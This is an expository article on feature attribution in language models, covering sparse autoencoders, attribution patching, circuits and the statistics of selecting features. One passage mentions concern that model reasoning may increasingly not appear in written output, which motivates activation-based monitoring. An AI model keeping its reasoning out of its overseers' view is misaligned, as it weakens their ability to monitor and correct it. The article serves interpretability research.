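# Feature attribution in neural networks and the statistical validity of selecting features after clustering

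## Internal features, and the problem of testing what a search has found

Feature attribution is the attempt to find which of a neural network's internal features produce a given behaviour, and how much each one contributes. A researcher might ask which features make a language model write "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject. The search usually narrows thousands of candidates to a short list. Ordinary statistical tests can be invalid for features selected this way, because they assume that the researcher chose the hypothesis before looking at the data. Selective inference is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem, and interpretability researchers have begun to use its methods.

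### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, which later layers use. In Pythia-70M, a small public model, each activation has 512 entries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that people cannot understand activations by reading the raw numbers.

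Many neurons (the units of a network's layers) are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection, which makes it hard to interpret a network one neuron at a time. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in image models that fire for both "poetry" and "dice". It also reports that when GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity.

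Superposition is one proposed explanation for why a single neuron responds to a mixture of features. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more features than that must use overlapping directions, which does little harm if the features are seldom active together. On this account, the unit to look for is a direction in the activation space, not a single neuron.

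Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire disputed that account in October 2026. One much-cited neuron in an image model fires for foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata reads it as a detector of pointed shapes, since it also fires for cats' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, compared with 1.7% of the model's neurons in 2023. The 2023 figure matches GPT-4's 5,203 successes, so the two percentages rest on different standards of success. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* similarly warns about comparing the 1.7% with Cammarata's estimate of roughly 90% for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that knowing some of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture.

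Other evidence also favours neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons gave a near-perfect account, roughly the number of learned features needed. The statistical problem arises with either kind of unit, since searching the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL raises the same questions as searching any other list of that length.

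### Sparse autoencoders

The usual way to obtain directions instead of neurons is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation $h$, the SAE and the loss it minimises in training are

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction loss}}+\underbrace{\alpha\lVert z\rVert_1}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}$$

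The encoder multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant, and applies a function $\sigma$ that turns negative values into zero. The result, $z$, has one entry for each dictionary item, or latent, and most entries are zero on any one input. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the fixed direction of one latent. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat h$, the sum of these directions weighted by the entries of $z$.

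The reconstruction loss penalizes the difference between the SAE's output and the original activation. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the entries of $z$, weighted by $\alpha$. Training keeps every decoder direction at length one, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the directions, without becoming any sparser. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

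In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of this kind on small Pythia models. One latent fired almost only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next, as one would expect of a feature that helps produce "let's" and possessives.

Dictionaries are large. The SAE in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025), for example, has 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional activations, or 64 latents per dimension.

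### Driving a behaviour

To say that a feature drives a behaviour, a researcher first needs a number that measures the behaviour, called the behaviour score. Arora and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents", and took the difference between its logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens, for "are" and "is". An association score measures how a feature's activation varies with the behaviour score across inputs, without any intervention on the network. A correlation is the simplest example.

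A feature drives the behaviour if changing the feature changes the behaviour score. That is a causal claim, and testing it takes an intervention, a deliberate change to the activation during a run. Cunningham and colleagues' formula for one kind of intervention covers the common ones. Let $d_j$ be the decoder direction of latent $j$, $z_j$ its value in the current run, and $\bar z_j$ the value that the researcher wants it to have. For a chosen set $S$ of latents, the new activation is

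$$h'=h+\sum_{j\in S}(\bar z_j-z_j)\,d_j$$

Ablation removes the feature by setting $\bar z_j$ to zero, or to the latent's average over a dataset, which is less likely to push the network into a state that never occurs in practice. Patching copies $\bar z_j$ from a run on another input. Cunningham and colleagues patched values from a sentence about Alice and Vanessa into a run on the same sentence with Bob in place of Vanessa, and measured how closely the model's predictions then matched those for the Vanessa version. Steering adds the feature by increasing $\bar z_j$. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes the best-known case, in which Anthropic boosted a Golden Gate Bridge feature in its model Claude, and Claude then brought up the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant.

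Running an intervention for every latent on every prompt takes a lot of compute, so researchers often start from attributions, which use gradients to estimate what an intervention would do.

Such features are useful for monitoring models and changing their behavior. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a growing concern at Anthropic that reading what models write may catch fewer problems because more of their reasoning does not appear in the text, and says this makes tools for inspecting activations more urgent. Goodfire has put SAE-based detectors of personal data into production with the Japanese company Rakuten. Steering can change a model's behavior without retraining, and ablation can remove a spurious cue. If a classifier of film reviews relies on the director's name, a researcher who finds the responsible latent can delete it and check whether the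 classifier remains accurate.

Studying a model's internal features begins with a large search. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript produces thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them related to syntax or particular words. Anthropic's researchers tried averaging the model's activations over a whole conversational turn before training the SAE, which leaves far fewer features to read.

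### P-values, intervals and false discoveries

Suppose a researcher has a few thousand prompts and wants to know whether one latent is related to the behaviour. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no relation. A researcher who tests at the 5% level counts any p-value below 0.05 as a finding, and so gets a false positive in 5% of the cases where there is no relation.

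A confidence interval gives a range rather than a yes-or-no answer. The procedure for a 95% interval produces ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For example, Cammarata's figure of about 70% from 500 neurons has a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 74%. This interval accounts for chance in which neurons were sampled, but not for mistakes in judging whether a neuron has one meaning. It would be invalid if he had picked the 500 because they seemed to have one meaning.

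If an SAE has 32,768 latents, none of them related to the behaviour, testing each one at the 5% level will produce about 1,638 false positives on average (32,768 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the smallest p-value will typically be about 0.00003. A researcher who reported the latent with that p-value without mentioning the other 32,767 would appear to have very strong evidence. Uncorrected tests of this sort once showed apparent brain activity in a scan of a dead salmon.

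Real dictionaries presumably contain some latents that matter. Suppose 200 of the 32,768 are related to the behaviour and the test detects 80% of them. The list then holds 160 true findings and about 1,628 false ones, so about 91% of it is wrong even though every test had its stated false positive rate. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among all those reported, and a researcher can choose a procedure that keeps it below a stated level such as 10%.

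Controlling the FDR at 10% limits the expected share of false discoveries, which is an average over many repetitions of the whole study. The share in any one list may be higher or lower. Enkhbayar selected 129 latents related to sentiment with a procedure meant to hold the FDR at 10%, and concluded that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 were false, which is a stronger claim than the procedure guarantees.

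### Double dipping

The count of 1,638 comes from running many tests. A related but separate error is double dipping, which Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) describe in *Inference conditional on selection* as naively using the same data to select a statistical question and to answer it. They trace the worry to the 1940s and quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community."

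Double dipping tends to exaggerate effect sizes. Suppose a researcher ranks all latents by association score and reports the top one's score with a confidence interval. That latent ranks first partly because its association is strong and partly by chance, so its score is too high on average. Neufeld and colleagues simulated this problem 2,000 times, choosing the largest of several noisy measurements and putting an ordinary 90% interval around it. The interval contained the true value in less than 1% of simulations when the candidates did not really differ, 78% when the differences were medium, and 89% when they were strong. Selection has little effect when one candidate is far ahead because the same one ranks first in nearly every sample.

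Researchers can use the data to choose which features to test without biasing the test, as long as the choice does not depend on the relation being tested. Before testing anything, Enkhbayar cut the 32,768 latents down to the 512 with the highest average activation. That cut ignored which sentences were positive or negative, so it could not favour latents that matched the labels by luck, though it could still discard a rare latent that matters.

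The simplest remedy is to test on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in the selection. Arora and colleagues selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated the result on 40 others. Statisticians have also developed corrections that reuse the same data but account for the selection event, the fact that the data led the analyst to this hypothesis.

### What is random when the network is fixed

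A p-value requires a source of randomness, but a trained network has very little, because the same prompt produces the same activation every time. The randomness has to come from outside the trained network, and the choice of source determines what a finding is about.

In most studies, the randomness comes from the sample of prompts. A small p-value then suggests that the relation would show up again in fresh prompts of the same kind, run through the same network and the same SAE. It doesn't indicate whether the relation would hold in a different network.

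A second source is the training seed, the number that fixes a network's random starting weights and other random choices. Two networks with the same design and data but different seeds may organise themselves differently. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looked for attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, that help resolve ambiguous words. Most of that work used two trained models. The paper treated it as an open question whether the results would hold across seeds, and also ran the analysis on nine versions of Pythia-14M that differ only in the seed. Large-scale structure may vary less between seeds than individual features do. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found strikingly similar large-scale structure in four models with different seeds, though the similarity was in maps of whole models, not in individual features.

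SAE training also depends on a random seed, and the evidence on its effect is much fuller. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed and paired up their latents. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched its partner's. Only 30% of latents were shared for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. Some of the unshared latents had good explanations, so an interpretable latent may not appear in an SAE trained with a different seed.

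A later study found less instability. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. They compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test to pass. Most latents reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing many of the unstable latents barely changed the model's predictions, while removing far fewer stable ones clearly worsened them. As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in each run, so each SAE seems to divide a common region differently.

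*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also found that fewer latents matched across seeds in larger dictionaries: 91.8% in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The largest also allowed twice as many latents to be active at once, and Paulo and Belrose found that this alone lowers the overlap. Researchers usually search large dictionaries, where a latent with a very small p-value may still have no counterpart in an SAE trained from another seed.

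### Grouping columns and grouping rows

The data for such a search form a table with a row for each example, a column for each latent, and a column for the behaviour score. Researchers often group the examples or the latents before they test.

Grouping the columns puts together latents that fire on the same examples or point in similar directions. Each hypothesis is then about a family of latents instead of one, and the number of hypotheses changes. If the grouping ignores the behaviour score, it does not bias a later test of whether a group is related to that score. Grouping the rows puts together examples with similar activations, and researchers usually then test which latents differ between the groups. Biologists do the same when they cluster cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters. In both cases the test compares the same values that formed the groups,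 so some difference is bound to appear even when all the examples come from a single population.

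## Estimating a feature's effect from gradients

Interventions such as activation patching measure a feature's effect directly, but they need a separate run of the network for every feature on every prompt. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count each neuron separately at each token, which gives 2.7 billion neurons to test for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. With an SAE, only the active latents need testing, because ablating an inactive one changes nothing. Even so, with 50 active latents per token, the same prompt would need about 51,000 runs to cover one layer.

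Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from the gradient, a vector that gives the rate at which the behaviour score changes with each entry of the activation.

### One backward pass for every latent

Let $F(h)$ be the behaviour score that the rest of the network computes from the activation $h$, and let $\Delta$ be the edit that an intervention makes to $h$. The true effect is $F(h+\Delta)-F(h)$. For a small edit, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

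$$F(h+\Delta)-F(h)\;\approx\;\Delta\cdot\nabla F(h)$$

The right-hand side is the attribution. To compute it, we multiply each entry of the edit by the matching entry of the gradient and add the products. The edit for latent $j$ is $(\bar z_j-z_j)\,d_j$, as before, so the latent's attribution is $(\bar z_j-z_j)\,\big(d_j\cdot\nabla F(h)\big)$.

The saving comes from the fact that the gradient is the same whichever latent the researcher wants to edit. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains networks, starts at the output and works back through the layers. One such backward pass gives the gradient at every layer and token, and each latent then costs only a dot product. The common interventions differ only in the edit, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write out:

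| Intervention on latent $j$ | Edit to the activation | Attribution, with $g=\nabla F(h)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | $-z_j\,d_j$ | $-z_j\,(d_j\cdot g)$ |
| Mean-ablation, with average $r_j$ | $(r_j-z_j)\,d_j$ | $(r_j-z_j)\,(d_j\cdot g)$ |
| Patching from a run with value $z'_j$ | $(z'_j-z_j)\,d_j$ | $(z'_j-z_j)\,(d_j\cdot g)$ |
| Steering by an amount $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\,d_j$ | $\varepsilon\,(d_j\cdot g)$ |

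If the intervention applies to several tokens, the researcher sums the attributions over them and then averages over prompts. A latent that is inactive on a prompt has a zero-ablation attribution of zero but may have a large steering attribution, so a ranking of latents means little unless the researcher specifies the intervention.

All four edits leave the SAE's reconstruction error $e=h-\hat h$ unchanged, so the network receives the edited reconstruction plus $e$. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) also computes an attribution for the error, which shows how much of a behaviour depends on what the SAE failed to capture.

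The error $e$ must also stay fixed during the gradient computation. If the software recalculates $e$ as $h-\hat h$, any change in a latent shifts $\hat h$ and $e$ by opposite amounts, so every latent's gradient is zero. The preprint of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by treating $e$ as a constant in the backward pass.

### A worked example

Suppose the activation has two entries, $h=(1,2)$, and the behaviour score is their product, so $F(h)=2$. The gradient is $(2,1)$. Suppose the SAE reconstructs $h$ from two active latents, A with direction $(0.6,0.8)$ and B with direction $(0,1)$, each with value 1. They sum to $(0.6,1.8)$, which leaves an error of $(0.4,0.2)$.

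The attribution for ablating A is $-1\times(0.6\times2+0.8\times1)=-2.0$. Ablating A actually moves the activation to $(0.4,1.2)$ and the score to 0.48, a change of $-1.52$, so the attribution overstates the drop by about a third. Steering A by 0.1 is a smaller edit, and the estimate of 0.2 is much closer to the true change of 0.2048. For ablating B, the attribution of $-1$ is exact because the score is linear in the second entry.

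Dropping the SAE's error would lower the score from 2 to 1.08 even with no latents edited. The example also shows that effects need not be additive. Ablating A and B together changes the score by $-1.92$, while their separate true effects sum to $-2.52$ and their attributions sum to $-3$.

### When the gradient is close to zero

The estimate can be much worse where the score has levelled off. Suppose the score is the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends, and $x$ is the value of a single latent, currently 10. The score is 0.99995 and its slope is 0.000045, so the attribution for ablating the latent is $-10\times0.000045$, or about $-0.0005$. Ablation actually moves $x$ to 0 and the score to 0.5, a change about 1,100 times larger than the estimate. A researcher ranking latents by attribution would overlook this one, even though ablating it halves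 the score.

Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the original activation to the edited one:

$$\Delta\cdot\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\nabla F(h+t_k\Delta),\qquad 0\le t_k\le 1$$

With enough points, the result approaches the true effect of the edit, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. Marks and colleagues use ten evenly spaced points, starting at the edited value. In the sigmoid example, those points are the integers from 0 to 9, and the estimate is $-0.625$, against a true effect of $-0.500$. Moving each point to the middle of its interval gives $-0.500$. Using ten points requires at least ten times as many backward passes, and can require more because features in successive layers cannot share them.

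Kramár and colleagues found the same flattening inside attention heads. A head compares a "query" vector from one token with a "key" vector from each earlier token, and a softmax function turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. When only one key changes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid above, so a weight close to 0 or 1 has almost no gradient. Their method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less computation than two ordinary runs.

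AtP\* also corrects for cancellation, which occurs when a component raises the score directly but lowers it through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is $-0.90$, the total is 0.10. Estimating the indirect effect as $-0.99$, a 10% error, shrinks the estimated total to 0.01. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect would leave only the direct effect of 1.00.

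Both corrections are meant to catch important components that attribution patching misses. False positives matter less, because researchers can patch the top-ranked components directly and discard those that have no effect. Kramár and colleagues then patch random subsets of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of subsets that contain it with that of subsets that do not, and use a t-test to get an upper confidence bound on the largest effect missed. This is not double dipping, because the gradients determine which components remain and the random subsets supply separate measurements for the test. The bound assumes that the effects of components roughly add up.

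### How accurate the estimates are

Guo and colleagues compared attributions with measured effects for SAE latents in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. When they steered by small amounts, the median ratio of measured effect to attribution was between 1.000 and 1.001 in all four models. When they ablated single latents, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of the cases where ablation had any effect, while the latents' association with the behaviour predicted it in 17–35%. When they steered by a latent's maximum observed activation, attribution still gave the right sign for nearly all latents. At five times that amount, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for most latents.

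Where the error comes from is the subject of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They split it into a second-order term and a remainder:

$$F(h+\Delta)-F(h)-\Delta\cdot\nabla F(h)=\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta+\text{remainder}$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. In the example with two latents, this term is 0.48 for ablating A, exactly the gap between $-2.0$ and $-1.52$. Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the layers after the edited component. Correcting with only the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

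Zhang and Wang compute the second-order term with one extra backward pass and divide it by the attribution to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The score is 0.24 for latent A and 5 for the sigmoid. The sigmoid's score correctly indicates that its estimate is unreliable, but adding the second-order term only moves the estimate from $-0.0005$ to $-0.0027$. Large edits like this one need several smaller steps, each with its own correction. With five steps, they cut the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B, where integrated gradients would have taken about 25 days of GPU time per task.

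These errors follow a pattern. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 carried 80% of the total error in one test, and that a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. Averaging over more prompts therefore does not remove the error, and a confidence interval for an average attribution can be narrow but centred on the wrong value. The pattern also makes the error correctable. They patched a small sample of components exactly, took the median error and added it to the remaining estimates. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with spending the same computing time on exact patching of the largest estimates. For effects averaged over many prompts of a factual task, corrections learned from a few earlier prompts removed 75–79% of the error.

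The worst results come from *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), which tested attribution patching on a transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained to track nested brackets. The method was meant to predict how much the loss would rise when a component's output was replaced with its average. In five trained copies of the model, the correlations between predicted and measured effects were $-0.218$, $-0.194$, $-0.632$, $0.110$ and $0.585$. Each correlation comes from only ten components, and a correlation of $-0.218$ from ten points has a 95% interval of roughly $-0.75$ to $0.48$. The predictions were therefore useless here, but the results don't show that they reliably point the wrong way. On Pythia-70M the correlation was 0.05, from six layers and eight short texts. Integrated gradients reached more than 0.9995 on the small models and 0.98 on Pythia, though McCann notes that it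 must agree with the measurement apart from rounding in the steps.

McCann's explanation is that the gradient is small and noisy once training has converged. This matters most when the behaviour score is the training loss. Slightly shrinking a component's output is equivalent to shrinking its output weights, which training could adjust. At a minimum of the loss, small weight changes have no first-order effect on the average loss, so the estimated effect of removing any component is close to zero, however much its removal would actually raise the loss. The argument does not cover a score that training did not minimise, such as the difference between two logits on chosen prompts. McCann also replaced whole heads and layers, which are much larger edits than ablating one latent. Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to work better for small components and suggest ordinary patching for whole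 layers.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues used these estimates to find sparse feature circuits, which are networks of latents that together account for a behaviour. They treated each latent and SAE error at every layer as a node. To study subject-verb agreement, they took pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and scored each node by the estimated effect of patching it from one prompt to the other, averaged over pairs. They kept the nodes whose average effect exceeded a threshold in absolute value. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients.

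Edges connect the nodes. In the preprint, Marks and colleagues estimate the effect that an upstream node $u$ has through a downstream node $v$ as a product of three factors:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_v F}_{\text{score's response to }v}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\nabla_u v}_{v\text{'s response to }u}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{(u'-u)}_{\text{edit to }u}$$

When other nodes lie between the two, they subtract the paths that run through those nodes to avoid counting the same effect twice.

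To test a circuit, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained on prompt pairs they had not used to find it. About 100 nodes explained most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so for Gemma 2 2B. When the nodes were neurons, explaining half took about 1,500 and 50,000 respectively, although Arora and colleagues later found much smaller neuron circuits for the same kind of task. The comparison also favours the latents because their circuits include SAE errors, and each error is a whole vector that can carry far more information than one neuron. The threshold sets the circuit's size but does not control an error rate, so the held-out pairs are the only protection against nodes that scored well by luck.

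The same paper introduces SHIFT, a way to correct a classifier by ablating features that a person judges irrelevant. The researchers trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then computed each classifier's circuit, read text that activated each latent, and ablated the latents they judged unrelated to profession (55 of 67 for Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 for Gemma 2 2B). They tested the classifiers on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% is chance, and "worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

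| Accuracy on balanced data (%) | Original classifier | Random latents ablated | SHIFT | SHIFT, then retrained | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: profession | 61.9 | 61.8 | 88.5 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| Pythia: gender | 87.4 | 87.5 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 49.4 |
| Pythia: worst group | 24.4 | 24.4 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 91.9 |
| Gemma: profession | 67.7 | 67.3 | 76.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemma: gender | 81.9 | 82.3 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 50.6 |
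| Gemma: worst group | 18.2 | 18.0 | 50.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The retraining used the original biased biographies, so the classifiers came close to the ideal without any examples that separated gender from profession. Ablating random latents is a weak control, since most latents in a large dictionary are probably inactive on any given biography. A stronger comparison used the balanced labels to pick the 55 latents that mattered most for predicting gender in Pythia. It matched SHIFT's 88.5% accuracy on profession but had a lower worst-group accuracy of 62.9%. However, the people judging the latents had built the bias into the data, so the experiment does not show how well someone would do without knowing what to look for.

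### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic instead rebuilt the model so that features interact linearly. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input rather than reconstructing a single activation. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the output of the MLPs (the blocks of neurons) in that layer and every later one. Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model built from features. For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts.

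For closer agreement on one prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors and freeze two other parts of the computation at their values on that prompt: the attention weights and the scaling factors that normalise activations. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and every feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier features. The attribution graph for the prompt has nodes for active features, input tokens, errors and possible outputs. The weight of the edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is

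$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of all the linear paths from $s$ to $t$. A source with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the target's input, and one with activation 2 and a weight of $-0.25$ contributes $-0.5$. If these are the only edges, the target's input is 1.5, and the target fires if that exceeds its threshold. An edge weight therefore measures a direct contribution to another feature on one prompt. A feature's influence on the final answer has to be added up over all the paths that lead there.

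Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers keep only the parts of the graph that most influence the output, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, and then group similar features by hand. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making such graphs for public models.

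The edge weights are exact for the rebuilt model, but the original model may work differently. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original and compared the effects on later features with the influence calculated in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72. One layer after a change, the two models responded in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but their responses diverged over the following layers, especially in size. Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that token, so a feature that acts mainly by directing attention may be missing from the graph's explanation.

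## Why a feature that tracks a behaviour may not drive it

Attribution needs a gradient for each behaviour score. Many researchers look for features by association instead. They compare each latent's activation on two contrasting sets of prompts, or correlate it with how well the model does a task, and then steer or ablate the highest-ranked latents. Some of these track the behaviour but hardly affect the output. Others respond to something that accompanies the behaviour, such as a turn of phrase.

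Guo and colleagues give an example in which Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked latents with FDFI, a measure of importance that allows for correlations between latents, and selected 39 for the task of naming a country's language. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter of the size. The gradient predicted both changes closely. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, by a rule that required attribution to have done better on the task, so it doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

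### What natural prompts cannot show

An association score depends only on the activations and behaviour scores that natural prompts produce. Guo and colleagues prove that such data do not in general determine an intervention's effect. Networks that respond differently to the intervention can produce exactly the same data, because the intervention may move the activation in directions that natural prompts never do.

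Suppose an activation has two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are equal on every prompt, and the behaviour score is $x_2$. A researcher who regresses the score on $x_1$ finds a slope of exactly 1 and predicts that raising $x_1$ by 1 will raise the score by 1. The true effect is 0, because the score does not depend on $x_1$. No statistic from these prompts could reveal the mistake, because a network with score $x_2+t(x_1-x_2)$ would give the same data for any number $t$, and in that network the effect is $t$.

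The general proof uses the same trick. Let $h_1$ be one of the observed activations and $w$ a direction perpendicular to every difference between observed activations. Now replace the behaviour score $F$ with

$$F_t(h)=F(h)+t\,w\cdot(h-h_1)$$

The added term is zero on every observed prompt, so it leaves every correlation, rank test and regression coefficient unchanged. But it changes the gradient by $t\,w$ and the attribution by $t\,w\cdot\bar\Delta$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average edit. If any part of $\bar\Delta$ lies outside the directions in which the prompts vary, $w$ and $t$ can be chosen to give the attribution any value, positive or negative.

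The result assumes that the researcher cannot rule out functions such as $F_t$, but someone with the network's weights can do so by computing the gradient. The result is also weaker when the prompts are many and varied, because they cover more directions. In the experiments, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions the prompts covered, largely because Guo and colleagues compared groups of at most 11 prompts, which can vary in at most ten directions.

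More prompts would not fix the usual practice of scoring one latent at a time. If the second entry in the example were $x$ plus a little independent noise, a regression on both entries could give the right answer with enough prompts, but a regression on the first entry alone would still give a slope of 1. Real latents overlap this much, since for the median latent selected in each model, the rest of the activation predicted roughly 99% of the variation along the latent's direction.

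### Where the prediction goes wrong

Researchers call a regression of this kind a linear probe. Guo and colleagues' probe measures how far the activation at the last token extends along a latent's decoder direction, and regresses the behaviour score on that one number. Its coefficient gives a prediction, $\rho$, for any edit $\Delta$. Let $g=\nabla F(h)$, and let bars and $\mathbb{E}$ stand for averages over prompts. Let $v$ be the change in the whole activation that, across natural prompts, goes with the change that the edit makes in the probe's input. In the example, the edit is $(1,0)$ but $v$ is $(1,1)$. The gap between the prediction and the average attribution is then exactly

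$$\rho-\mathbb{E}[\Delta\cdot g]=\underbrace{\big(\rho-v\cdot\bar g\big)}_{\text{slope error}}+\underbrace{(v-\bar\Delta)\cdot\bar g}_{\text{omitted variables}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta-\bar\Delta)\cdot(g-\bar g)\big]}_{\text{covariance of edit and sensitivity}}$$

The slope error, which Guo and colleagues call the Stein residual, arises because a regression fits a line through prompts that may be far apart, while the gradient measures the network's slope at each prompt. It disappears if the behaviour score is a linear function of the activation. The omitted-variable term is the effect of everything that varies with the latent on natural prompts but does not change during the intervention. The covariance term matters when the size of the edit varies with the network's sensitivity to it. Steering makes the same edit on every prompt, so its covariance is zero, but ablation removes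 more from prompts where the latent is more active, so its covariance can be nonzero.

Guo and colleagues give a small case for each term. The table adds the actual average effect of each edit.

| Activation on natural prompts | Behaviour score | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual effect | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ or $1$, equally often | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | slope error |
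| $(x,x)$ | second entry | add 1 to the first entry | 1 | 0 | 0 | omitted variables |
| $0$ or $2$, equally often | $x^2/4$ | ablate | $-0.5$ | $-1$ | $-0.5$ | covariance |

In the last case the probe happens to be right, and the attribution is off by a factor of two because ablation is a large edit to a curved function. The formula explains the gap between the probe and the attribution, but only an intervention can show whether the attribution is accurate.

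### How large the gap is in real models

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in the four models they had used to check the accuracy of attributions, with an SAE at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks also included giving antonyms and adding numbers, and the behaviour score was the log-probability of the correct answer. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. Within each task they compared only prompts with the same answer and length, because differences between answers and lengths made up 63–82% of the typical coefficient in a probe fitted to all of a task's prompts at once.

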